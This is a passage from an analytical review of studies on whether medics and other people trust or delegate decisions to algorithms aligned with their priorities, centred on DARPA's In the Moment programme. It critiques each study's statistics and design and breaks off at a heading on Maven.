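Cohn and colleagues ran the first structured test, which they called a dry run, with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. Participants worked through scenarios in text and in virtual reality. Each scenario tested one attribute, either lives saved or quality of life. The researchers had algorithms imitate 14 to 16 target profiles, and participants rated their trust in a decision-maker after each block of scenarios. The alignment score did not predict trust for either attribute.

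With so few people, this result is weak evidence against a small effect. If the true correlation were 0.22, a study with one rating from each of 32 people would detect it only about 22% of the time. Three independent ratings per person would raise that to about 58%, but several ratings from one person are never fully independent. The dry run is better evidence against a large effect. Even with one rating per person, it would have detected a true correlation of 0.5, DARPA's target for Phase 2, about 84% of the time.

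Cohn and colleagues blamed the method. They thought they had used too few probes, that the algorithms had been trained on too narrow a range of behaviour, and that participants often could not see the trade-off clearly enough to apply their own priorities. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after they knew the result, and similar explanations could be given for any failed test of the hypothesis.

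For the next experiment, the team retrained the algorithms, added injury severity scores, cut each scenario to six probes and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. This time, participants were more willing to trust and delegate to decision-makers who matched them on lives saved. The results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Because the team made all these changes at once, the experiment cannot show which one produced the improvement.

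In the shorter scenarios, Cohn and colleagues kept only the six probes that they used when participants judged the decision-makers. If participants had already answered those probes, they may simply have recognised their own answers. Harris would naturally approve of someone who had matched five of Harris's six choices. To show that Harris trusts a decision-maker who shares an underlying priority, the researchers would need to measure that priority on one set of cases and show Harris decisions on another.

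After the weak results for quality of life, the team rescored the same experiment by calibrating against a reference population, and alignment then predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. There are good independent reasons to use the new method, and it preserved the earlier result for lives saved, as a better measure should. But a researcher who tries two unrelated scoring methods on an attribute with no real effect has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. The chance is smaller if the methods overlap, as these do, but larger if the researcher would have tried a third method had the first two failed. Rescoring the dry run the same way would have been a useful check, if the reference population had answered the dry run's probes, but Cohn and colleagues report rescoring only the later experiment.

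DARPA's other contractor for measuring attributes, BBN, worked with Kairos Research on tests of the same hypothesis. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) presented a short paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at a conference in Santa Clara in May. A journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), followed in October. It concerns triage decisions on which experts disagree, and its title reports a positive result for both trust and delegation. The evaluation team's slides list two of the conference paper's researchers, Amy Summerville of Kairos and Alice Leung of BBN, among the primary researchers, so the team's study is not a fully independent check on their work.

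### Civilians and explanations

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians without medical training, 218 of them from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. They wrote the scenarios in pairs so that participants would not recognise one they had already answered. In one pair, both scenarios include a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, but the injury, its cause and the child's sex differ. Participants made their own choice in the first scenario, then judged a decision-maker's choice in the second. The alignment score was 1 if the two choices matched and 0 if they were opposite.

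A matching choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = 0.02). If half of participants would agree that a decision-maker with the opposite choice is trustworthy, an odds ratio of 1.87 would raise that share to 65% for a decision-maker with the matching choice. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.25, so the effect could be anywhere from slight to large. Smith and colleagues describe matched participants as 1.87 times as likely to give higher ratings, but this treats odds as probabilities and would put the share in this example at 94% instead of 65%.

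Simple correlations between alignment and trust were 0.15 in the Reddit sample and 0.22 in the Amazon sample. Their p-values exaggerate the evidence. They are consistent with a calculation that treats each participant's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people. The odds ratio is more reliable because it comes from Smith and colleagues' regression, which accounts for repeated ratings by the same person.

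A more basic problem is that participants rated statements about both the decision-maker's trustworthiness and its "alignment with their decision-making approach". Participants who chose to treat the child, and noticed that the decision-maker did too, should agree that it decides as they do, whether or not they trust it. Some of the reported link between alignment and trust may therefore reflect participants noticing alignment rather than trusting the decision-maker.

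Smith and colleagues also varied the explanations. One group saw the decision-maker's reasons by default, another could reveal them by pressing a button, and the last saw no reasons. The researchers concluded that explanations help mainly people who already agree with the decision. Their own regression points the other way. Combining its coefficients gives these odds ratios for a higher trust rating, compared with participants who saw no reasons:

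| | Decision matched the participant's | Decision was the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons displayed | 1.11 | 1.48 |
| Reasons behind a button | 1.12 | 1.57 |

These differences are well within what chance could produce, so the pilot does not show whether explanations help either group. The two interaction terms, which test whether the effect of alignment depends on the type of explanation, have p-values of 0.89 and 0.36. Even the overall drop in trust without explanations has a p-value of 0.10. If the differences were real, explanations would help most when the participant disagreed. That would make sense, because someone who has made the same choice already knows one reason for it.

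The result is harder to apply to medics because the participants were civilians. It also does not show whether the small unit in DARPA's example, which has little medical training, would trust an algorithm. To learn that, researchers need to test whether novices trust an algorithm that matches a respected expert when it contradicts their own judgment, which none of these experiments did.

### The study of military medical staff

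McVay and colleagues provide the best evidence for the hypothesis, because they tested new participants on new attributes. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii: 52 combat medics, seven emergency medical technicians, six nurses, six physician assistants, three paramedics and one person whose role they do not specify. They analysed data from 64 and do not explain why they excluded the other 11. They list no doctors, so the study does not test DARPA's other example, a trauma surgeon who commands a hospital and delegates to an algorithm.

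The slides are undated, but the work is probably from 2025 or 2026 because the algorithms had to match several attributes at once. Kitware describes this as an aim of the phase that began in April 2025.

The researchers measured each participant's attributes and then picked the most and least similar targets for the algorithms to imitate. Participants rated aligned, baseline and misaligned decision-makers separately and also chose between pairs of them. The main results are:

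| Outcome | Attributes in the target | Observations | Effect of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | One | 189 | Correlation 0.22 (p = 0.002) |
| Trust rating | Several | 256 | Correlation 0.23 (p < 0.001) |
| Choice of the aligned algorithm over the baseline | Several | 256 | Odds ratio 2.75 (p < 0.001) |

Participants chose the aligned algorithm over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. Given the low p-values, the link between alignment and trust is unlikely to be due to chance. The two correlations are similar.

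The correlations are also small. Alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The other 95% comes from other factors, such as how trusting a participant is in general, how they use the rating scale and what else they noticed about the decisions. Both correlations are below DARPA's preliminary Phase 1 target of 0.3, and further below 0.5. DARPA specified an intraclass correlation, which is slightly different but normally no higher than an ordinary correlation. The evaluation team therefore met DARPA's original target for choices but apparently not its target for trust.

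If anything, the design inflated the correlation. The researchers showed each medic the closest and most distant targets available, which widened the range of alignment scores and made a relationship easier to detect. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists. But if a hospital were choosing between two algorithms that both matched its commander fairly well, alignment would probably explain even less of the difference in trust.

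A small but consistent preference could explain why medics choose the aligned algorithm so often even though alignment accounts for so little of the variation in their ratings. Suppose medics' general level of trust varies with a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, and every medic rates the aligned algorithm exactly half a point above the baseline. Alignment then contributes a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625 to a total of 1.0625, or 6%, which gives a correlation of 0.24, but every medic would choose the aligned algorithm. In a forced choice, each medic compares the two algorithms directly, so differences in general trust between medics don't affect the result. The size of the preference doesn't affect it either, so a preference of a twentieth of a point counts as much as one of three points.

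The odds ratio is harder to interpret because McVay and colleagues do not say what one unit of alignment is. One extra unit would raise a 50% chance of a medic choosing the aligned algorithm to 73%. That would be a strong effect if a unit is the typical difference between two algorithms, but a much weaker one if it is the full range from no match to a perfect match.

The 85% is also uncertain. If it comes from 256 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%. But 64 people made those choices. If each person always chose the same way, there would in effect be only 64 choices, and the interval would widen to between 76% and 94%. Even 76% is well above chance and above the 60% that DARPA wanted in Phase 1.

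These results also support the general idea behind the earlier positive ones, that people respond to a match in attributes. They do not confirm the rescored result for quality of life, which is not one of the four attributes on the slides (merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay).

### Matching the medic or pleasing everyone

Cohn and colleagues argue that alignment must explain any variation in trust, because all participants saw the same scenarios and did not know who had made the decisions. But a decision-maker can be unpopular for reasons unrelated to alignment.

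Suppose 18 of 20 medics would treat the more badly injured casualty regardless of unit, and the other two would put their own unit first. For the 18, the aligned decision-maker is the one who ignores the casualties' units, and the misaligned one favours its own. If all 20 medics find favouritism untrustworthy in somebody else, including the two who would do it themselves, 18 of them will rate the aligned decision-maker higher. Alignment would then predict trust in the data, even though the medics were responding to decisions that they all approved of.

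Only the two medics in the minority can settle the matter. They are responding to the match if they give higher ratings to the decision-maker who favours its own unit, but the hypothesis fails for them if they prefer the impartial one. With 64 participants and several attributes, only a handful may be at the unpopular end of each scale, so researchers would probably have to recruit such people deliberately. The civilian pilot has the same problem, because if nearly everyone treats the child, nearly every matching decision-maker does too.

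This distinction affects what a commander should buy. If medics' trust depends on how closely the algorithm matches them, each medic or commander needs an individual setting, which requires measuring each person. If their trust depends mostly on the algorithm making decisions that almost everyone approves of, they would trust a single well-chosen setting nearly as much. Comparing an algorithm set to Harris with one set to the average medic would distinguish between these explanations.

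### Refusing both algorithms

When medics are forced to choose between two algorithms, they can choose the aligned one 85% of the time even if most of them would refuse to delegate. For example, only five of 20 medics might be willing to delegate, four to the aligned algorithm and one to the baseline. If 13 of the other 15 dislike the aligned algorithm less than the baseline, it gets 17 of the 20 forced choices, or 85%.

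The actual share who would delegate might be far higher than a quarter, since the 85% is compatible with almost any figure. The correlation with trust doesn't help either, because it would stay the same if every medic rated every decision-maker one point lower. Adding a third option, "I would decide myself", would answer the question with almost no extra effort. Cohn and colleagues did ask participants how willing they were to delegate, which is closer to what DARPA wants to know, but a rating on a form doesn't commit participants to delegating.

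Forced choices are sensitive to small differences, and they stop cautious participants from giving every algorithm the same middling score. They suit a buyer who has already decided to use an algorithm and needs to pick one, but they don't show whether medics will switch it off.

An experiment could get closer to real delegation by giving participants something to lose. For instance, each medic could triage ten simulated casualties under a time limit, with the option of passing any of them to the algorithm, knowing that colleagues would review the outcome. The number passed on would measure delegation directly, and the researchers could see whether it rose with alignment. DARPA's current web page for the programme, *In the Moment*, lists among its goals virtual-reality tests of whether people will delegate decisions to the algorithms.

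DARPA's original design also included an experienced human among the decision-makers, as a control and to see whether people prefer human decisions. But the evaluation team's slides list only aligned, baseline and misaligned AI. Without a human for comparison, nobody can tell whether people trusted the aligned algorithm as much as they would a competent colleague, or only more than the baseline and misaligned ones.

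### Trust in a machine that participants do not recognise

Hiding the source of the decisions is a good way to test the narrow question of whether people prefer decisions that resemble their own, but it does not show how they would treat a decision-maker they knew was an algorithm. Participants who imagine a human medic may assume that the medic noticed the casualty's colour, would change course if the casualty got worse, and would be held accountable for a mistake. They may drop those assumptions when they learn that the medic was a program.

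Knowing that a decision-maker is an AI could affect the results in different ways. It might lower every rating by the same amount, so that alignment would still matter but fewer medics would delegate. It might make medics refuse to delegate whatever the algorithm's priorities, so that alignment would hardly matter. Or it might make alignment more important, if medics worry that machines don't share their values and are reassured by evidence that they do. Telling a random half of participants which decision-makers are AI would distinguish these possibilities. It would also keep the benefits of blinding, since the other half would still judge only the decisions.

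In an earlier, small study, people did know. The triage experts in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* worked with a program that took its priorities from their own questionnaire answers, and all of them said they trusted its decisions. Two also found that its explanations took too long to review, and left patients with the program without reading the explanations. Trusting the program in this way saves time but gives no protection against a bad decision.

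Participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiments did not see alignment scores either, and had to sense a match from a few decisions. In use, a medic would more likely have some assurance that the algorithm had been set to their priorities. In its 2022 call for bids, DARPA said that the owner of a self-driving car has no independent way to know how the car's priorities compare with their own, so their sense of the risk is uncalibrated. DARPA wants the alignment score to provide that information. The blinded experiments test whether the score predicts trust among people who cannot see it, but not whether showing people the score would make their trust more accurate. A medic might, for example, rely too heavily on an algorithm with a score of 0.9, even though an algorithm with that score could still make the opposite choice to theirs in the case at hand.

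Medics in these experiments also learn very little about the algorithm's competence. They see it choose among plausible options, and do not see it mistake a minor wound for a fatal one. To learn whether alignment leads people to overlook errors, researchers could vary both alignment and competence, showing some participants a well-matched algorithm that misjudged injuries and others a poorly matched one that judged them well. If medics preferred the first, aligning an algorithm with them would make it more trusted and less safe. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, call it essential to evaluate whether aligned systems are "actually better and more trusted", but the trust ratings and forced choices measure only whether they are more trusted.

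### The British trials

The British trials of October 2025 could help with some of these problems. 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that scientists measured attributes at a desk and then in virtual reality, and asked participants whether they would trust the simulated lead medic enough to delegate. Participants could answer no to this question, which they can't do when choosing between two algorithms.

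The trials also measured quantity and quality of life, the two attributes from Cohn and colleagues' experiments. Analysts could therefore use the trial data to test whether the rescored result for quality of life holds for new people, if they fix the scoring method before looking at the answers.

A positive result would not be directly comparable with the American figure of 85%, because the lead medic was either aligned or misaligned with the participant. It is easier to prefer an aligned medic to a misaligned one than to a neutral baseline. The scientists also used DARPA's hardware and methods, so the trials would repeat any flaw in how those methods measure attributes. The trials can show whether the American findings hold for British medics, but they are a weaker check on whether the measurements are valid.

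The public accounts of the trials give no results. The government's March 2026 article describes the design and says that the findings will inform further research. Langford reported in April 2026, in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, that the analysis was still under way. The trials are therefore not yet evidence for or against the hypothesis, although some articles about them give the impression that British medics have already accepted the technology.

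The government argues that a positive result could save lives, because medics who were more confident about delegating could triage larger groups faster. This holds only if the algorithm triages at least nearly as well as the medics would. An algorithm that made medics faster but sent more of the wrong casualties to surgery could lead to more deaths, and greater trust in it would then increase the number.

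### Who built, paid for and tested the systems

DARPA funded the American experiments, and its contractors ran them. Soar Technology's staff reported the dry run and the following experiment, both of which tested the company's own measurements. Some of the same people co-wrote the civilian pilot. Kitware received $11.5 million to lead a team that builds the algorithms (Kitware, 2023). Having CACI as a separate evaluator gives some protection against bias, but the slides it produced with staff from two of the contractors under evaluation list no conflicts of interest.

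Cohn and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, but that does not make their data wrong. They published the null result of their dry run, described what they changed afterwards and warned that personalised algorithms could amplify bias, for example by giving low priority to patients with severe disabilities. People who wanted only to promote the product would have left that out. Kitware, whose language-model algorithm was one of the systems in those experiments, writes that Phase 1 showed increased trust and willingness to delegate, and does not mention the null result.

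The greater risk comes from the many choices researchers make between collecting data and reporting it, such as which attributes to keep, which participants to leave out, how to score a profile and which comparison to put first. Researchers who expect a positive result can make each choice in good faith and still report too high a figure. An outside team could reduce that risk by publishing its analysis plan in advance and recruiting its own medics. It would not have to build the decision-makers from scratch, because Kitware has released the code for its algorithms.

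## Wider experiments on letting machines make moral choices

Harris might think differently about an algorithm that treats the driver if he knew it was an algorithm, or if he could refuse it. The American medics who chose between two unlabelled decision-makers did not know whether they were choosing an algorithm, and could not refuse one. Researchers outside DARPA's programme have run experiments in which people know they are dealing with a machine and can often make the decision themselves. Most participants were civilians and few of the decisions involved triage, but the experiments test assumptions that the medic studies did not.

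### Whether machines should be allowed to decide

As Hüholt and Szech recount in *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people dislike machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and military action, even when the decisions turn out well. Bigman and Gray attributed this to people's belief that machines lack a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. Transparency and human oversight reduced the aversion somewhat.

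Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, found the same dislike in a setting closer to triage. They asked 771 British adults how acceptable it was for human staff or an autonomous computer program to make decisions about patient waiting lists, using statements adapted from Bigman and Gray's. On a five-point scale, human staff averaged 3.95 and the program 2.93.

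The preference for humans was easy to reverse, though. In a later experiment, 153 people read an imaginary review panel's ratings of programs and human staff, then judged which was more appropriate on a scale from −3 (human staff) to 3 (program). When the two performed equally well, the average answer was −0.24. It rose to 0.33 if the program was better at avoiding errors and equal in other respects, and to 0.89 if it was much better.

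Rolison and colleagues then told half of another 310 people that the list-maker, whether human or machine, had to follow strict rules, and the other half that the list-maker had to make its own. The answers hardly differed, averaging 0.01 with strict rules and −0.05 without. If people object to machines exercising moral judgement, they should have minded more when the machine made its own rules.

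These results are harder to apply to decisions on which experts disagree, because "error-free" implies that there is a right answer. A program could spot hidden bleeds better than Harris, but no panel could rate whether it chose correctly between the driver and the sergeant. Competence may overcome a mild dislike of machines without persuading Novak to accept a machine that has Harris's priorities. The scenarios were also hypothetical and concerned non-emergency care such as physiotherapy.

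In an online experiment about policing, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021, *Artificial fairness?*) varied whether an officer or an algorithm made an operational decision, and whether crime then fell. People considered the decision less fair and less appropriate when the algorithm made it. But reading about a successful use of the algorithm was linked to more trust in the decision and, through that trust, to more support for police use of algorithms. Good outcomes would reassure medics less when decisions are difficult, since the driver's survival is weak evidence that treating him was right.

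### Delegating a real decision

In all these experiments, participants judged an arrangement from the outside. Hüholt and Szech instead gave people a moral decision to make themselves or hand to somebody or something else. Their two experiments had 5,639 participants in total.

By default, a $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, but each participant could switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Strong evidence supported both charities, which reduce deaths among children under five. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten. Before choosing, half of the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then apply. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome.

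| Participants and decision | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people, mainly students; real donation | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| German and American public; real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| German and American public; hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

The preference for the AI was clear in both experiments (p < 0.001). It did not depend on whether the first group chose which charity would receive money or which would lose it. Among the public, the preference was much larger when the donation was real, because more people then delegated to the AI and fewer to a person. Hüholt and Szech write that delegation to the AI was 40% less likely when the decision was hypothetical, but this misreads an interaction term that combines the change in delegation to the AI with the change in delegation to a person. The odds of delegating to the AI were only about 17% lower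 when the decision was hypothetical.

Bigman and Gray's finding can still be correct, because someone can believe that machines should not make moral decisions and still hand one over when the alternative is making it themselves. In every group, most people kept the decision themselves, so the experiments show only that an AI was more attractive than a random stranger. A medic would more likely compare the algorithm with an experienced colleague.

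People who found the choice hard were more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 41% of those who called the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who called it very easy. The decisions that DARPA wants algorithms to make may therefore be the ones that people most want to hand over, whether to a person or a machine.

### Delegating to avoid responsibility

Hüholt and Szech think that many participants delegated to escape responsibility. In their view, leaving a moral choice to a random stranger is hard to justify, because the stranger's judgement is presumably no better than one's own. But hardly anyone knows how good an AI is at moral choices, so people can persuade themselves that it would choose better. They can then avoid the decision and still feel that they did the right thing.

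The best evidence for this comes from participants' ratings of AI's ability to make moral decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. A settled opinion of AI should not depend on whether money is at stake, so some people probably adjusted theirs to suit the situation, but the effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations.

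People who delegated also said they felt less responsible, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and by a further 0.24 points if they delegated to the AI. But this may be because people who wanted little responsibility were more likely to delegate.

The reasons participants gave in the first experiment fit the theory less well. The published percentages correspond to 68 people who delegated to the AI and 27 who delegated to a person. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a reason for 13 of the 68 and 12 of the 27, almost the same number in each group. More people delegated to the AI mainly because 30 expected it to make a better decision, while only one expected this of another participant. Hüholt and Szech can reply that "it will decide better" is what someone avoiding responsibility would say. If so, researchers cannot use the stated reasons to distinguish self-deception from an honest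 belief in the AI.

Even participants who sincerely believed the AI would make better decisions had little reason to, because they received no information about how it worked, what its developers had trained it on or how good it was. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. The 30 people who expected better decisions from it were therefore relying on an imitation of people much like the strangers whom the other group mostly refused to trust.

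This is a problem for treating willingness to delegate as a measure of trust, let alone trustworthiness. In the model behind DARPA's programme, people take the risk of delegating if their trust outweighs it. If delegating also relieves them of responsibility, they may do it whenever trust and relief together outweigh the risk. Suppose that, on a common scale, Harris's trust in an algorithm is 4, the risk is 6 and the relief is worth 3. He delegates, and an observer who only counts delegations concludes that his trust is at least 6. If the relief disappeared, for instance because Harris learned he would have to explain the algorithm's choice to the driver's family, he would make the decision himself, although the algorithm had not changed.

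A desire to avoid making decisions is unlikely to explain why American medics chose the aligned algorithm in 85% of forced choices, because either algorithm would have made the decision for them. That desire would matter much more in an experiment that counted how many casualties medics passed to an algorithm. Researchers could check for it by giving some medics a visibly worse algorithm. If exhausted medics passed nearly as many casualties to the bad algorithm as to the good one, the count would mostly measure how much they wanted to avoid the decisions.

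### Refusing a collaborator with different goals

*Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024) describes an experiment at Arizona State University that is closer to DARPA's question. Each of 132 participants played a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Every patient had scores for severity, profit and the benefit to the clinic's relationship with its patients. Lee told participants to maximise the total score while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for each point by which they fell short of that margin.

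After choosing their patients, participants saw the total scores of a plan from a fictitious collaborator, which Lee described as either a person or an automated system. The aligned collaborator's plan met the target, while the misaligned collaborator's plan put too much weight on profit and missed it. Participants could keep their own plan or adopt the collaborator's.

Of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator, 39 adopted its plan, while none of the 66 with a misaligned collaborator did. This is the largest effect of alignment in any of these experiments, and it is consistent with the medics' preference for aligned algorithms. But the misaligned plan had broken a rule that carried a penalty, and participants could see this from the totals, so they could reject the plan without taking a view about values. Similarly, Harris and Novak would both reject an algorithm that treated the man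 with the broken finger.

The real disagreement about values came from the 38 participants who, against their instructions, gave priority to the most severely ill patients. Several explained that severity should always come first in healthcare. The "aligned" collaborator shared the experimenter's goals, not theirs, which probably helps to explain why 27 people turned down a collaborator that had found the best possible plan by the official standard. Even a perfect match was not always enough, since five of the ten people who had already found the same optimal solution as their aligned collaborator still kept their own version.

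Lee's participants also seem to have preferred people to machines, which conflicts with Hüholt and Szech's result. In Lee's study, 24 participants delegated to a human collaborator and 15 to an automated one. Lee reports that this difference was not significant (p = 0.15), but the test compared only those two numbers and left out everyone who refused to delegate. If 33 people were paired with each kind of aligned collaborator, 73% delegated to the human and 45% to the machine, and standard tests comparing those rates give a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.05.

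The human collaborator had some advantages that Hüholt and Szech's random stranger did not. Lee's descriptions included the collaborator's work background, and some participants took the person to be more expert than they were. Others delegated to spare the collaborator's feelings or to help their career. Those two motives don't apply to an algorithm and are unrelated to whether its recommendation is good.

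### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

A machine can make the decision that Harris would make for reasons that he rejects, or share his reasons and reach the opposite decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which kind of agreement people want. Applied to Harris, who wants to save as many lives as possible, their three AI advisers might look like this:

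| What the adviser shares with Harris | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Treat the driver | More people are likely to survive |
| Decision only | Treat the driver | He was hurt while protecting others and deserves priority |
| Reasons only | Treat the sergeant | If he recovers, he can help to save other casualties |

The 121 participants, from Britain and the United States, filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read the advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or spend more time with one's children. For each dilemma, they chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar one.

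They chose the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. The differences were 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7) and 10.1 points (3.9 to 16.2), respectively. Park and colleagues suggest that people value an alternative that starts from what they care about. Harris might learn less from hearing his own opinion again than from an argument that treating the sergeant would save more lives.

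However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values family above achievement might still want the promotion, to pay for their children's education. For that person, the adviser that supposedly disagreed would have given the answer they wanted, for reasons they shared. If this happened often, people may have liked that adviser because it agreed with them on both the decision and the reasons.

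Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would consult on new tasks, allow to draft a message for them to check, or allow to act for them, for example by choosing a charity or screening job candidates. Preference now shifted by 12.9 points (5.0 to 20.6) from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both. The lead of the adviser that shared both was 6.7 points for consulting, 8.9 for drafting and 1.6 for acting, none of which could be distinguished from zero. If the shift had happened because people care more about the decision when the adviser can carry it out, the lead should have been largest for acting. The shift may instead have happened because participants could no longer read what the advisers would say and had to guess from earlier replies.

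Among people who would let an adviser act, each of the three advisers got about a third of the choices. The medics strongly preferred the aligned algorithm, but the experiments made different comparisons. Here, every adviser shared something with the participant, and none represented a baseline or a complete mismatch. The medics also judged decisions they could see. Alignment may strongly affect which decisions people approve of but only weakly affect which machine they would send into an unfamiliar situation. That would be a problem for a human-off-the-loop algorithm, which a commander has to approve before anyone knows what cases it will face.

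The amount of authority an adviser would have clearly affected whether participants wanted one at all. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The tasks were the same for consulting and acting, so the 26-point rise between them (19.8 to 32.2) is good evidence that people are more reluctant to let a machine act than to hear its opinion. A study that forces participants to choose between two algorithms cannot record these refusals.

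| Experiment | What participants knew about the machine | How often they let it decide or act |
|---|---|---|
| Hüholt and Szech, public, real donation | Only that it was an AI | 30% |
| Lee, aligned automated collaborator | Its background, priorities and total scores | About 45% |
| Park and colleagues, acting for the participant | Its replies to eight dilemmas | 62%, choosing among three advisers |

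The tasks differ too much to say that knowing more about the machine caused the higher rates, and none involved a medic with a casualty. But every rate is well below 85%, and in every experiment a substantial minority or a majority of participants kept the decision for themselves.

### Assuming that a machine agrees

People who delegate to a machine because they think it would choose as they would may be mistaken. In a study by He and colleagues, 300 Americans made nine economic choices involving risk, patience, generosity and cooperation. They then predicted what the AI chatbot GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

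When people could give away some of 100 tokens, and the recipient would get double the amount given, they gave 29 on average. They predicted that the AI would give 33, but it gave 64. In a game where two players could cooperate or betray each other, 57% of people cooperated. They predicted a rate of 51% for the AI, but its rate was 10%. In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from what people chose to what the AI chose. In the ninth, a bet with a 35% chance of winning, people predicted a difference in the wrong direction. They staked 32 of 100 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would stake 36, but it staked 12.

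Participants also assumed that the AI resembled them personally. In the problem with doubled tokens, a participant who gave 20 more tokens than another also predicted that the AI would give about 10 more, although the AI's choice did not depend on who was asking. People with more experience of AI did this about as much as everyone else. Another 300 participants made similar assumptions about other people, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

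He and his colleagues show that such mistakes can make a better-aligned machine more harmful. In the earlier blood reserve example, the loss is the square of the error, and Harris expects a loss of 9 if he decides himself. Suppose he notices only half of any difference between the algorithm's priorities and his own.

| Real difference | Difference Harris perceives | Loss he expects from delegating | What he does | Actual loss |
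|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 4 units | 16 | Decides himself | 9 |
| 5 units | 2.5 units | 6.25 | Delegates | 25 |

Harris is worse off now that the developers have brought the algorithm closer to his priorities, because it seems good enough to use when it is not. Similarly, people with very unusual preferences can do better than people with moderately unusual ones, because they are more likely to notice that the algorithm does not share their preferences and so make the decision themselves.

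GPT-4o is an old model, and people may predict newer ones better. The tendency to project one's own preferences onto a machine should last longer, since it appears whenever people with different preferences predict the same answer. If an algorithm were set to Harris's priorities, he would be largely right to assume that it will choose as he would. The danger is greater when he assumes this of a baseline algorithm or one set to the hospital commander's priorities.

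The medics in DARPA's experiments had some protection against this mistake because they saw several of each algorithm's decisions before rating it. A medic who receives an algorithm without seeing such a sample may trust a poor match almost as much as a good one. The link between alignment and trust would then be even weaker in practice than the modest correlation found in the experiments.

### What the people affected want

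The children who might have received mosquito nets or vitamins had no say in whether participants left the decision to an AI, and people may want different things when they are the ones affected. Hüholt and Szech describe a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider of a fictional layoff decision, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than those acting for somebody else. When deciders were acting on their own behalf, the people affected preferred a human. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was relief from responsibility, which benefits the decider but not the person who loses the job.

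*Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 470 people with serious heart conditions, mainly in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. They were asked about the decision to implant a defibrillator, a device that can stop a dangerous heart rhythm with an electric shock. It can save a patient's life, but surgery carries risks and some patients live in fear of the shocks. Weighing a longer life against its quality is partly a matter of values, as it is for Harris and Novak.

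On five-point scales, average support for using AI to help with such decisions ranged from 3.8 to 4.1 in the three main countries. Patients' wish to take part in the decision averaged 4.3 to 4.6. Support for delegating the decision to algorithms averaged only 2.6 to 2.8, even though this scale also included the milder idea that clinicians should base their decision on a model's output.

Support for delegation depended heavily on what the technology was called. It averaged 3.13 for "personalised risk prediction models" and 2.18 for "AI", a gap of about one standard deviation. Many risk models use AI, so part of this gap must reflect what people associate with the word. Lindinger and colleagues conclude that patients reject full delegation, but 3.13 is slightly above the midpoint, so the conclusion fits AI better than risk models. The gap also suggests that hiding the machine's identity, as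 DARPA's evaluators did, could substantially change people's apparent willingness to delegate.

Patients found the survey through patient groups and social media and completed it online, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most heart patients. That makes their reluctance to delegate more striking. Their answers also concerned a decision that normally allows time for discussion. A casualty who is losing blood cannot share in the decision, and might accept an algorithm if the alternative were a medic too busy to examine him.

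A heart patient can ask that the decision reflect his own priorities, because only he has to live with the device. The sergeant and the driver may each want the supplies, so a decision between them cannot follow both their priorities. They might still agree beforehand on how to choose between them, perhaps by a public rule or the judgement of a medic from neither unit. Matching the algorithm to Harris could make him more willing to use it without making it more acceptable to the sergeant or the driver. None of these experiments asked people to imagine being one of the casualties and say whose priorities the algorithm should follow.

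## What military decision-support systems in use show

No military is known to use In the Moment's algorithms on operations, so the nearest field evidence comes from software that helps staff find and rank targets. Staff who use these tools face questions of fact, such as whether a building is a school, and questions of value, such as how much harm to civilians a commander should accept. Harris and Novak disagree only about values, so a mistake about a building is poor evidence on whether medics should want an algorithm that shares their priorities, but much better evidence on whether people under pressure check the software's output.

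### Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran

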